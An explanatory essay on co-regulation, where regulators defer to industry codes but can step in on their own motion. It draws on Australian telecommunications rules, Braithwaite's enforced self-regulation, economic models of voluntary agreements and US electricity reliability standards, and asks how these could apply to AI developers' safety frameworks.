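# Co-regulation: regulators that defer to industry codes but can intervene on their own motion, and its use for AI safety frameworks

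## What does it mean for a regulator to defer to an industry code?

Under co-regulation, an industry body drafts a code for its members, and a public regulator accepts the code, oversees it and can enforce or replace it. This lies between self-regulation, where an industry or firm alone writes and enforces its rules, and rules written by the state. Governments have tried co-regulation in telecommunications, online safety, electricity and finance. The companies that train the most capable AI models now publish their own safety rules, which raises the question of whether a regulator could oversee and enforce those rules in the same way.

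Australia's telecommunications regulator first relied on an industry code and later decided to write its own rules. The industry body, Communications Alliance, drafted the *C628:2019 Telecommunications Consumer Protections (TCP) Code* (2019), which covers selling, contracts, billing, credit and debt. According to the code, it applies to every phone and internet provider in the country, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), can enforce it. The industry began revising the code in 2023. ACMA (2025) refused to register the new draft, which it considered better than the old code but still too weak on responsible selling, credit assessments, disconnection and information about mobile coverage. It gave the industry body 30 days to fix the 2019 code. In March 2026, ACMA (2026) announced that it still had no code fit to register and would write a binding standard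 itself.

In this case, the Telecommunications Act 1997 required ACMA to defer by giving the industry an opportunity to draft a code before imposing a standard. iTnews' *ACMA to set safeguards for telco consumers directly* dates the start of the code's revision to May 2023, so almost three years passed before ACMA took over the drafting. The 2019 code stays in force until the new standard begins. The extent of the code's own failure is less clear than the announcement suggests. ACMA cited network outages, failures of the emergency number, the shutdown of the 3G network and irresponsible selling, but only the selling falls plainly within the subjects that ACMA lists for the code.

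One part of the code had gone the same way earlier, by a different route. ACMA (2024) concluded that the rules on customers in financial hardship were "not working effectively", and the communications minister directed the regulator on 6 September 2023 to write a standard. As the Internet Association of Australia's *Understanding Financial Hardship Standard* (2024) told its members, the standard took effect on 29 March 2024, less than seven months later. In that instance ACMA acted on an order. An own-motion power is a regulator's legal power to investigate or act on its own initiative, without a complaint or referral, and the decision of March 2026 was of that sort. (The legal conditions for using such powers vary a good deal between statutes, and a later section takes them up.)

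### Who writes, approves, monitors and punishes

Most arrangements between pure self-regulation and direct rules differ on four points, and a government can hand over control of one while keeping control of the others.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who approves | Who monitors | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry or the firm | No public body | The industry or the firm | The industry or the firm |
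| Co-regulation | An industry body, for all its members | The regulator | The regulator, often with the industry body | The regulator or a court |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, for itself | The regulator | The firm's compliance staff, under the regulator's audit | The firm disciplines staff; the state prosecutes breaches |
| Management-based regulation | Each firm writes a plan, on headings the regulator sets | Often nobody in advance | The firm, with inspections | The regulator or a court |
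| Direct rules | The legislature or regulator | No separate step | The regulator | The regulator or a court |

"Ratification" here means a regulator's formal acceptance of a privately written text, whether the regulator calls it registration, approval or a finding of adequacy. This step distinguishes co-regulation and enforced self-regulation from similar forms of regulation.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan for them, but largely lets the firm decide what the plan contains. Around 1980, for example, American rules required companies that produced, distributed or stored oil to prepare a spill prevention plan along lines set by the Environmental Protection Agency and have an engineer certify it. The agency read the plan only if oil was spilt, but a company that departed from its plan risked a civil penalty of $5,000 a day even if no official had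 seen the plan.

### Braithwaite's proposal of 1982

That example comes from Braithwaite (1982), *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the article that gave the approach its name. Braithwaite, a criminologist writing about corporate crime, started from a shortage of inspectors. In 1968, a private association of American securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members. The following year, the federal regulator inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian drug factory, the American parent company normally sent three inspectors, who came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Company inspectors could also set traps that government inspectors had no legal authority to set, such as slipping under-strength samples into a laboratory's work to see whether anyone reported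 them.

A firm that is able to police itself may still be unwilling to. Braithwaite argued that a firm left alone will stop the violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing, but will commonly ignore advice that would hurt its profits for long. His scheme was meant to keep the benefit of the firm's knowledge while giving it a reason to comply.

1. The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances.
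2. The agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax, and citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment before it decides. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards in legislation.
3. The company sets up an internal compliance group, independent of the managers whose work it checks, to monitor observance and recommend discipline.
4. If management overrules the group or leaves a violation uncorrected, the compliance director must report this to the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
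5. The agency audits the compliance group, makes occasional spot inspections and prosecutes. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, although the company wrote the rule.

The fourth step is the most important, and it includes a bargain about secrecy. Drug companies had objected that their internal quality units would write less frankly if the Food and Drug Administration could read every report, and the agency had agreed not to ask for the reports routinely. Braithwaite would have let a company keep its compliance reports confidential as long as it followed them, but the agency would learn of any report the company defied.

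He gave about eleven reasons for preferring this to uniform government rules, several of them based on the fact that a rule for one company can be short and exact. In accounting, for example, most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so vague that any defendant could find an eminent accountant to swear to its practices. A detailed code covering every business from a corner shop to a bank would have been unworkable. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, a prosecutor would only have to show that the company had broken them. These rules could also change faster. When researchers found a new industrial carcinogen, firms that could protect their workers would do so at once, while the agency argued with the rest. The other reasons include wider coverage, more room for new methods, lower public cost, and managers' greater commitment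 to rules they had written themselves.

Parts of the scheme already existed. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities approved and enforced them. American coal companies wrote plans for supporting mine roofs. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for ignoring the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking a rule written by a company and approved by the government. In a case about car emissions, a federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications in its approved application, even though Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits. Under any regime built on company-written rules, a company breaches the rules by departing from the approved text, whether or not the departure does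 harm.

No industry, however, combined public enforcement of private rules with publicly monitored private enforcement, so the article is a proposal supported by working parts. Braithwaite was open about its weaknesses:

- *The cost of approval.* An agency would have to read thousands of sets of rules. Mine officials told him that most plans took a couple of working days and unusual ones up to thirty, and he guessed that savings on enforcement would cover the difference.
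- *Capture*, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the firms rather than the public. Campaigners turn up to fight over a national standard more readily than over one factory's permit. For some hazards, such as coal dust, he wanted a national limit with no bargaining at all.
- *Evasion.* Company lawyers would spend longer on the drafting than any official would spend on the reading. To this, he wrote, there could be "no satisfactory answer", except that businesses also find the loopholes in complex public rules.
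- *Dependence of the compliance group.* Management can always punish awkward staff through budgets, travel approvals and bad offices. This worried the readers of his drafts more than anything else.
- *Small firms*, which cannot sustain a separate compliance group and would still need government inspectors.

Braithwaite's answer to the worry that compliance staff depend on their employer was partly empirical. He had seen drug companies in which tough compliance groups often beat executives who wanted to put profit first. This is some evidence, but it comes from interviews, many of them confidential, and from an industry that has its own reasons to want strict quality departments, since a bad batch injures paying customers and brings lawsuits. It is much less clear that the result carries over to firms whose failures would mainly harm strangers. Approval also has a weakness, because officials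 can approve a familiar type of plan without much danger but are least likely to have the expertise that an unfamiliar one needs. The best example is in a footnote, where Braithwaite blamed the crash of an Air New Zealand airliner in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, partly on too little official scrutiny of an unusual route.

### The two pyramids

Ten years later, Braithwaite and the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres made the idea part of a wider theory in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1995, first published in 1992). They argued for combining persuasion with sanctions, and included an expanded version of the 1982 article as a chapter. The book is best known for two pyramid diagrams, which readers often confuse.

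The enforcement pyramid sets out how a regulator deals with a single firm. Persuasion is the wide base, where most cases should end. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, revocation of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate and moves back down if it does. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid "arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement to emerge in recent years".

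The other pyramid applies to whole industries, and its levels are kinds of regulation. From base to top, they are self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, direct rules whose violation officials may choose to punish, and direct rules whose violation they must punish. A government offers an industry the lowest level first and moves up if the industry abuses it. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of trying the cheaper and less coercive strategies until they fail. He adds that the visible capacity to escalate encourages cooperation at the lower levels.

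The pyramids are for different failures. If one phone company breaks a sound code, the regulator can sanction that company. If every company follows a code that permits bad selling, there is no breach to fine, and the regulator has to change the kind of rule. ACMA decided to do this in March 2026 for the rules that remained in industry codes, after those on complaint handling, financial hardship and domestic violence had already moved into standards. A regulator can therefore climb the industry pyramid in stages, without replacing a whole code at once.

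### Where an AI safety framework belongs

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses severe risks from its models and which safeguards it will apply. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. It sets capability thresholds at which each danger would become serious, describes the tests that show whether a model is near a threshold, and lists the protections that must be in place before the company trains the model further or releases it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, defines "critical capability levels" and pairs them with measures against theft and misuse of the model. Many frameworks also state who in the company decides whether to go ahead with further training or release.

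Such a framework looks much like the company rules that Braithwaite had in mind. One firm writes it for its own products, in terms that fit its own tests and organisation. If a regulator had to approve it and a breach were an offence, the result would be enforced self-regulation. If the firm had a legal duty to write and follow a framework but didn't need approval for it, the arrangement would be closer to the oil-spill plans. With neither approval nor a legal duty, it is self-regulation, however detailed the text. Co-regulation instead needs a code that developers draw up together, or that somebody draws up for them as a group, and that a regulator accepts for all who sign or fall under it.

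When each developer writes its own safety framework, two developers can be held to different standards for the same danger. Braithwaite counted this as a possible advantage, because an agency could demand more of firms that can comply cheaply, but it leaves outsiders with no common standard for comparing firms. A shared code provides one, but competitors have to agree on it. It also raises a legal worry that a firm's own rules do not, which is that companies end up governed by their rivals. Braithwaite noted that American courts had been readier to accept private rule-making where the government kept the final say.

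Industry bodies can also give firms somewhere to report dangers in a competitor's product, which no single firm's compliance group can do. Braithwaite gave the example of MER/29, an anti-cholesterol drug that two of its maker's competitors had tested and found dangerous. No industry body existed to receive their results, so they told only the manufacturer, which ignored them. An AI developer that discovers a danger in a rival's model would be in much the same position if the only rules were each company's own.

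## Why would an industry write strict rules for itself?

Complying with an industry code costs money, so competitors drafting one together have little reason to agree to much unless refusing would cost them more. Economists analyzed this reasoning from the 1990s on, as governments increasingly signed voluntary agreements with polluters instead of legislating. Their papers concern emissions, but most of the argument applies to any rule that costs firms money and mainly protects other people.

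### The threat behind an agreement

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut, knowing that a legislature may impose a cut if they fail to agree. With a single firm, an agreement that leaves both sides better off always exists in the model. The firm generally agrees to cut more as legislation becomes more likely, and if legislation is likely enough, the firm may agree to the cut that is best for society as a whole. (Later papers usually cite Segerson and Miceli's 1998 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.)

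An agreement lets a firm choose its own methods, which usually makes compliance cheaper. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) identifies two other benefits. Because each further unit of pollution costs more to remove than the last, a firm prefers a guaranteed, moderate cut to a gamble between no cut and a severe one. The regulator also saves the effort of getting a law passed.

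An example with illustrative numbers shows how the threat of government regulation affects how strict a code an industry will accept. Suppose that meeting a code of strictness a costs the industry a². A government standard would have strictness 10 and cost 1.2 × 10², or 120. The factor of 1.2 reflects that the standard leaves firms less choice of method. If there is no code, the government imposes its standard with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Refusing a code therefore costs the industry 120p on average, so it will accept any code for which a² is at most 120p.

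At p = 0.1, the industry would accept a code of strictness up to about 3.5, and at p = 0.5, up to about 7.7. It accepts the full 10 only once p reaches about 0.83, and even this assumes that a code is cheaper to follow than the standard. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, gave agreements no cost advantage, arguing that one would make it too easy to conclude in their favour. Without the factor of 1.2, the industry in the example would accept a code of strictness 10 only if the standard were certain to follow a refusal.

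### What the industry will offer

The figures above are upper limits, because the industry would prefer a weaker code and can often get one if it makes the first offer and the other side would find it hard to fight. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that consumers have to spend time and money to get a law onto the agenda. Firms can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that consumers no longer find it worth the time and money.

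*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry's decision to regulate itself as a three-stage game. First, the industry chooses a level of voluntary effort and cannot reverse that choice. A campaign group then decides whether to commit the resources needed for a political fight. If it does, the regulator proposes a mandatory level, which passes with a fixed probability.

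The same logic applies to a regulator that must use its own staff and political capital to intervene. Suppose that the regulator in the example judges codes only by their strictness, and that intervening uses resources it values as much as k points of strictness. If it leaves a code of strictness V alone, it gets V. If it intervenes, it gets 10 with probability p and V otherwise, minus k either way. It will stay out as long as V is at least 10 − k/p. With p = 0.5 and k = 2, the industry need only offer 6, although it would have accepted 7.7. If k rises to 4, an offer of 2 is enough, and if k is 5, the industry can offer 0.

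| Probability of a standard (p) | Average cost of refusing a code | Strictest code the industry accepts | Code it offers if it moves first and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 100 | 10 | 7.6 |

Lyon and Maxwell also found that a higher probability of regulation can lead an industry to do less, contrary to the usual advice to make the threat as strong as possible. This happens in the example when intervention costs little, say k = 1. If p is just above 0.1, a token code keeps the regulator from intervening. Between about 0.19 and 0.57, a code strict enough to satisfy the regulator would cost the industry more than risking regulation, so it offers no code. Above roughly 0.57, the industry pays for a strict code because the alternative is probably worse.

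That gap exists because the industry acts alone and the regulator promises nothing in return. Fleckinger and Glachant treat such a promise as the main difference between an agreement and plain self-regulation. If p = 0.5, k = 1 and there is no code to fall back on, intervening is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1, or 4, to the regulator. The regulator would accept any code stricter than 4, and the industry would accept anything up to 7.7, so they could agree on a code between the two. This seems to be an argument for formal ratification, as long as accepting a code gives firms some assurance that the regulator will leave it in place while it works.

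Some evidence suggests that firms respond to threats of this kind. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation and found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals as membership rose. The measure is indirect, since people who join such groups may also be customers or neighbours whose goodwill a firm wants. Lyon and Maxwell cite contrary evidence from 2004, when a growing number of American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions although the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. Their explanation is that firms did not know how costly a campaign would be for their opponents, and some did more than they needed to as a precaution.

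All of this takes p as given, but a regulator can try to raise it by gathering evidence and making its case to legislators. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator keeps working until the effort of raising p further is no longer worth what the law would add to what firms already do. A firm that cleans up somewhat in advance makes the law less valuable, so the regulator puts in less effort and legislation becomes less likely. When the regulator and the firm then negotiate, society ends up worse off than if the firm had not acted early. This result depends on the model's assumptions, since early action helps if the regulator can only legislate, and makes no difference if the regulator's effort changes how strict the law is instead of how likely it is to pass. Still, a moderately careful AI safety framework, published before any regulator asked for one, could reduce the pressure for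 a stricter one, whatever the developer's motives.

A firm may also sign an agreement with no intention of complying, simply to postpone the law, as Glachant points out. Most of the agreements in this literature were not legally binding, and the only punishment for breaking one was that the government might legislate later. Suppose the industry in the example treats a cost of 60 next period as equivalent to 48 today. At p = 0.5 it would sign a code of strictness 7.7, but it would comply with a code only if the strictness were at most about 6.9.

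A regulator that can enforce the code removes this problem, though firms can still gain by drafting slowly. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, ACMA and the Australian telecommunications industry should have found a new code that suited both. They didn't, possibly because the old code stayed in force, so each extra month of drafting delayed the cost of stricter rules.

### Firms outside the code

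Each firm in an industry would like its rivals to do the work that prevents government intervention. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't make the cut themselves. Firms that join the voluntary agreement share the reduction between them. The table lists firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

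| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If A joins, B earns $100 by staying out and $96 by joining, so it stays out. If A stays out, B earns $84 by joining and $64 under the tax, so it joins. One firm therefore makes all the cuts and the other free rides. The firms still meet the target, but wastefully, because one makes the expensive last cuts while the other skips its cheap ones. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so the agreement may never form.

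Dawson and Segerson conclude from a larger model that a voluntary scheme can work despite free riding. That is reassuring for pollution, where a tonne removed at one plant makes up for a tonne emitted at another, but much less so for dangerous products. One drug company's thorough testing does not protect patients who take a careless rival's drug, and the same would be true of two AI developers if either one's model could cause a disaster. A code for such products has to cover nearly every firm that could do the damage.

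Competition makes this harder. In the table, the firm that joins alone earns $16 less than its rival. The gap can grow if care also raises the cost of each unit sold, because the careful firm then sells less and others take part of its business. An AI developer that delays a model by two months for more tests gives its competitors that time to win its customers. Developers might all prefer everyone to test for longer but still be unwilling to go first. A shared code backed by a public regulator is one way for them to move together. Firms can also use such a code to hurt a rival. Lyon and Maxwell mention raising rivals' costs as a motive for voluntary action, and a large company might favour a strict code mainly because smaller ones can't afford it.

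Free riding can persist even when an industry association organises the joint effort, though some economists expect associations to overcome it. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a good deal of free riding among small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations. According to the survey, the main concern was the stability of the agreements more than pollution, since larger members may give up if too many others stay out. Agreeing on a code's content is also difficult. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) derived a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm that takes the hardest line on environmental control essentially determines the result. An association that needs every member's consent is likely to produce the code that its most reluctant member will sign.

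Co-regulation can use the law to deal with companies outside the industry group, as Australia does with its phone and internet providers. But the most reluctant members can still weaken the code while the industry is writing it.

### Knowledge, capture and tripartism

The discussion so far assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs. In practice it learns much of this from the firms, which have a reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration helps the industry by lowering the standard that the government would impose. If that standard stayed the same, exaggeration would gain the industry nothing in the worked example, because it would raise the apparent cost of the code and of the standard in the same proportion. If the benefits of strictness rise in a straight line, as Glachant assumes, a regulator that believes costs are double their true level will aim for a standard half as strict, 5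 instead of 10. At p = 0.5, the strictest code that the industry will accept then drops from 7.7 to about 3.9.

The same dependence is the reason for deferring to industry at all. Reiss (2012) argues that firms' knowledge can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that scholars should ask when a close relationship between the two serves the public interest and when it undermines it. She calls this an empirical question, but the answer for one industry may not apply to another. A regulator can check a phone bill without much help from the phone company, but testing whether an unreleased AI model could help make a biological weapon takes access to the model and skills that few people outside the developers have.

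The obvious objection is that the industry may capture the regulator, since the code's drafters and the regulator's staff meet for years, rely on each other and may later work for each other. In the example, a captured regulator behaves as though k were large even when stepping in would be easy. Lars Gårn Hansen, an economist at a Danish research institute, read a set of case studies and concluded that governments may often choose environmental agreements because these agreements move responsibility to industry bodies, which are less sensitive to criticism from environmental groups. If so, capture may come before the agreement and explain why the government chose it.

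Ayres and Braithwaite, whose enforcement pyramid depends on trust between firm and regulator, argued in their early-1990s article *Tripartism* that the conditions that foster cooperation often foster capture and corruption too. Officials who deal with the same firms for years and have discretion to forgive small breaches can build trust, but they can also do favours. The standard protections are to limit discretion, rotate staff and give each agency several industries to regulate, but each of these makes cooperation harder.

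They proposed bringing in a third party instead. Under tripartism, public-interest groups receive the regulator's information and a right to act on it, so they can object to a deal between officials and a firm. The regulator keeps its discretion and its long relationship with the firm, but has to be able to defend both. They also concluded, surprisingly, that some forms of capture are desirable. This makes more sense if capture includes any case where officials tend to favour the firm's preferred way of dealing with a breach, since a prompt repair can sometimes do more for the public than a prosecution.

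*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, faults them for not taking seriously enough "the subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups", and concludes that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better. A firm that can win over a regulator can also try to win over a campaign group, with donations, research money or seats on a committee. If that fails, the firm can usually outspend the group. A group may also have a narrow cause of its own, or use a right to sue to block settlements that would have helped the public.

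The critics are right that the third party can fail in the same ways as the second, but it is harder for a firm to influence a regulator and several competing groups than the regulator alone, particularly if any group can take over a case that another drops. Limited information seems a more serious problem. A group that shares the regulator's files learns nothing that the regulator doesn't know, and Braithwaite's own 1982 scheme would have let firms keep some compliance reports confidential. In AI, some test results could also help an attacker, so a regulator might have to restrict the files to a few vetted experts.

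### When the threat stops working

A regulator with all the powers it needs may still not worry firms if they can see that it lacks the staff to use them. Writing a standard takes lawyers, engineers and months of consultation. Fleckinger and Glachant count these resources as part of the cost of raising p, along with whatever else the regulator could have done with the time. A shortage of staff lowers the chance of success and raises the cost of each attempt. In the example, the industry's first offer was 6 with p = 0.5 and k = 2. If p falls to 0.3 and k rises to 3, the offer drops to zero, although the law hasn't changed.

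The threat also fails when a legislature has ruled out action. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes agreements in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheaper substitute for regulation, but Lyon suggests they may be weak tools that governments use because political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. The government then has only rewards to offer. Innes and Sam (2008) list some from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme, which let participants report less often and gave them more flexible air permits. Such rewards may encourage some effort, but a firm won't accept large costs for them.

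A legislature that might later be reluctant to act can write the threat into law in advance. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, studied such a policy for farm pollution, in which farmers first try to meet a target voluntarily and face a tax if they miss it. A regulator with a standing power to impose a standard can likewise act without a new vote each time, though the legislature can still cut its budget or repeal the power.

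Firms may also be able to leave. If moving abroad would cost the industry in the example 30, it would never pay 120 to meet the standard, so refusing a code costs it at most 30p. The strictest code it would accept at p = 0.5 falls from 7.7 to about 3.9, and even if the standard were certain to be imposed, it would not accept a code stricter than about 5.5. Leaving might be easier for a company that sells software over the internet, which might only have to stop serving one country, than for a factory, which has to be dismantled and rebuilt. The software company would then lose that country's customers, so the regulator of a large market can threaten it with a good deal more than the regulator of a small one can.

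## What lets a regulator step in on its own motion?

A regulator's budget, politics and the wording of the statute all affect how likely it is to replace an industry's code. Some laws let a regulator act only after the industry has missed a deadline or a code has failed, while others let it act whenever it thinks a change is appropriate. In each case, it matters what grounds the regulator needs, who decides whether those grounds exist, what the regulator may then do, and how long intervention takes.

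Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997 lets ACMA replace a failed code with its own standard. In the United States, the Federal Power Act lets the energy regulator order a standards body to write or rewrite a rule, but the regulator can't write the rule itself. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 goes further and lets the securities regulator change the text of a private body's rules.

### Replacing the code in Australian telecommunications

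Under section 117, in Part 6 of the Telecommunications Act, a body that represents part of the industry drafts a code and submits it to ACMA. The body must first invite comments from the industry and the public, and consult a consumer group, the industry ombudsman and the competition regulator. On matters of real importance to the community, the code must provide "appropriate community safeguards". ACMA must register a code that meets these conditions. It therefore can't refuse a code merely because it would have written a better one, although it has considerable discretion to decide which safeguards are "appropriate". In October 2025, ACMA refused to register the draft consumer code because it judged that the code did not provide appropriate safeguards.

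Under section 118, ACMA can ask an industry body to write a code on a particular subject without waiting for a draft. The body then has at least 120 days to do so. ACMA can make this request only if a code is needed and the industry is unlikely to produce one by itself within a reasonable time.

ACMA can write its own standard, which the Act confusingly calls an "industry standard", on any of these grounds:

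- Under section 123, ACMA asked for a code and the industry body did not deliver it, missed an interim target, or delivered a text that ACMA refused to register.
- Under section 124, no body represents that part of the industry, and none forms after ACMA publishes a notice inviting one.
- Under section 125, a code that has been on the register for at least 180 days is "totally deficient".
- Under section 126, such a code is deficient on some matters only, and the standard then covers those matters.

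In all of these cases, ACMA decides whether the ground exists. It must also conclude that a standard is necessary or convenient for protecting the community or regulating the industry adequately. No minister or court has to agree in advance. But if a code is deficient, ACMA must first tell the industry body what is wrong and give it at least 30 days to fix the problem.

In *Consumer Protection in the Communications Industry* (2008), the consultancy Galexia complained that section 125 was vague, with "no specific test of 'failure'" and no mechanism for monitoring whether companies complied with a code. The Act defines a deficient code as one that is not operating to provide appropriate community safeguards, but this nearly repeats the test for registration and includes no event or number that would establish that a code is deficient. The vagueness also helps ACMA, because a code can become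 deficient when the public comes to expect more, even if its wording stays the same and every company obeys it. ACMA relied on this kind of reasoning in March 2026, when it cited "the contemporary expectations of consumers".

ACMA had been considering the industry's new draft code since May 2025, according to ACCAN, the national body for phone and internet consumers. Refusing to register it in October did not in itself entitle ACMA to write a standard, because section 123 applies only to codes that ACMA has formally requested. ACMA relied instead on section 125 and on faults in the 2019 code, which is why it sent the 30-day repair notice. Section 125 sets a minimum time for the industry to respond, which ACMA says is 30 days, but no deadline for ACMA to decide. The decision came roughly five months after the notice, and ACMA still had to hold a public consultation on the new standard.

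A minister can avoid most of this procedure. Section 125AA allows the communications minister to direct ACMA to make a standard, whether or not an industry code has failed. Such directions led to the financial hardship standard and to ACMA's *Telecommunications (Customer Communications for Outages) Industry Standard 2024* (2024), which sets out what phone and internet companies must tell customers about network failures. A direction requires ACMA to act but leaves it some discretion over the content. Late in 2025, the minister ordered ACMA to amend the outages standard so that companies would keep public registers of their outages. According to iTnews' *ACMA ponders exemptions from new outage register rules*, ACMA then asked the industry whether some classes of company should be exempt.

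Australia used a similar sequence of request, registration and replacement for its online safety codes until November 2026, when Parliament voted to replace the codes with a statutory duty (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026).

### What the amendments of 2025 and 2026 changed

Until 2026, ACMA could also enforce a standard more easily than a registered code. When a company broke a code, ACMA could not penalise it straight away, "no matter how significant" the breach, as the communications minister complained in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Address at Parliament House*. ACMA first had to direct the company to comply, and could seek a penalty only if the company disobeyed, so a company could break the code once at little risk.

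The government wanted to remove this step. An early version of its bill had four parts: a register of providers, codes that ACMA could enforce directly, higher maximum penalties, and more power for the minister to increase on-the-spot fines (Griffiths, *Bills Digest No. 51, 2024-25*, 2025). The government introduced a later version on 28 August 2025, and the House of Representatives passed it on 14 May 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025*, 2025). By mid-October both houses had passed it. The maximum fine for breaching a code rises from $250,000 to more than $10 million, with the amount depending on the company's turnover or on what it gained from the breach (Orange City Life, *Telcos face stiffer penalties for misleading customers*, 2026). The parts on codes and penalties start the day after the bill receives Royal Assent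 (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 12, 2025-26*).

None of the four parts changed the grounds on which ACMA may write a standard, but they weakened one of the reasons ACMA had given for writing one. In March 2026 it said a standard would bring "stronger and more immediately available enforcement powers". About seven months later, Parliament made industry codes directly enforceable too, with much larger fines. The changes should help ACMA until the new standard begins, after which the main difference between a code and a standard will be who writes it.

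### Ordering a rewrite in American electricity

The American electricity industry wrote its own reliability rules for forty years. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the industry set up a voluntary council, NERC, after the north-eastern blackout of 1965, and NERC's standards were guidelines. In 2005 Congress made such standards compulsory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. NERC, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts standards for the high-voltage grid and can fine companies that break them. FERC certifies NERC for this job and approves each standard before it takes effect.

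Section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, allows FERC to approve a standard that is fair, reasonable and in the public interest, and requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC does not have to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. This division seems sensible, because the industry's engineers know more than officials about keeping a grid stable, but established companies might want technical rules that hurt their rivals. Congress also addressed this danger by requiring the standards body to be independent of the companies that own and operate the grid, and to prevent any single interest from controlling its decisions.

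If FERC disapproves of all or part of a proposed standard, it must send the proposal back to NERC and can't edit the text itself. But FERC may also, "upon its own motion or upon complaint", order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on a specific matter if it considers this appropriate for carrying out section 215. This ground is much wider than in Australia, because no standard has to have failed and NERC doesn't need to have had a chance to act first. The remedy is narrower, because nothing in section 215 allows FERC to write a standard if NERC's submission is poor. FERC can reject the submission and order another, and it can take action against NERC for disobeying an order.

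FERC used this power after an attack on 16 April 2013, when heavy gunfire wrecked equipment at the utility PG&E's Metcalf substation in San Jose, California. According to Energy Policy Update (2014), a blog on energy law, the public attention that followed prompted FERC to act. On 7 March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to propose one or more standards on physical security (*Reliability Standards for Physical Security Measures*, 2014).

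*Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), FERC's later decision approving the standard, gives the reasons for the order. FERC had found that physical attacks could cause instability or cascading failures on the grid, and that no existing standard specifically required companies to take reasonable steps against them. It had in effect identified a gap in the rules, and did not have to show that anyone had broken one. FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard requiring owners and operators to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them, carry out a security plan and have someone else check the work.

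| Date | Event | Days from FERC's order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2013 | Attack on the Metcalf substation | 325 before |
| 7 March 2014 | FERC orders NERC to propose a standard | 0 |
| 23 May 2014 | NERC submits one, 13 days early | 77 |
| 17 July 2014 | FERC proposes to approve it, with changes | 132 |
| 20 November 2014 | FERC approves it | 258 |
| 26 January 2015 | FERC's decision takes effect | 325 |
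| 1 October 2015 | Companies' duties begin, under the timetable FERC approved | 573 |

NERC met the deadline by waiving some of its own procedures and shortening the industry's comment and voting periods. FERC then spent 181 days reviewing the proposal, more than twice as long as NERC had taken to write it. The longest delays came before the order and after the approval.

FERC's main objection was to the word "widespread" in NERC's draft, which covered facilities whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC's order had mentioned only instability. FERC worried that the extra word would let companies count fewer facilities as critical, or make the standard impossible to enforce. NERC did not oppose a change but wanted to draft it through its own process, perhaps with different wording. FERC agreed and gave it six months from the decision's effective date. The standard went ahead in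 the meantime, so the dispute left no gap in protection. But if FERC had been able to amend the text itself, it would have deleted the word in November 2014.

FERC also dropped its proposal to let government bodies add facilities to a company's list of critical sites or remove them, because it could audit the lists and penalise companies instead. The approved standard requires each company to have an unaffiliated expert check its list and its security plan, but the company may reject the expert's advice if it documents its reasons. This is similar to the management-based regulation of the oil-spill plans, except that it adds a review by an outside expert.

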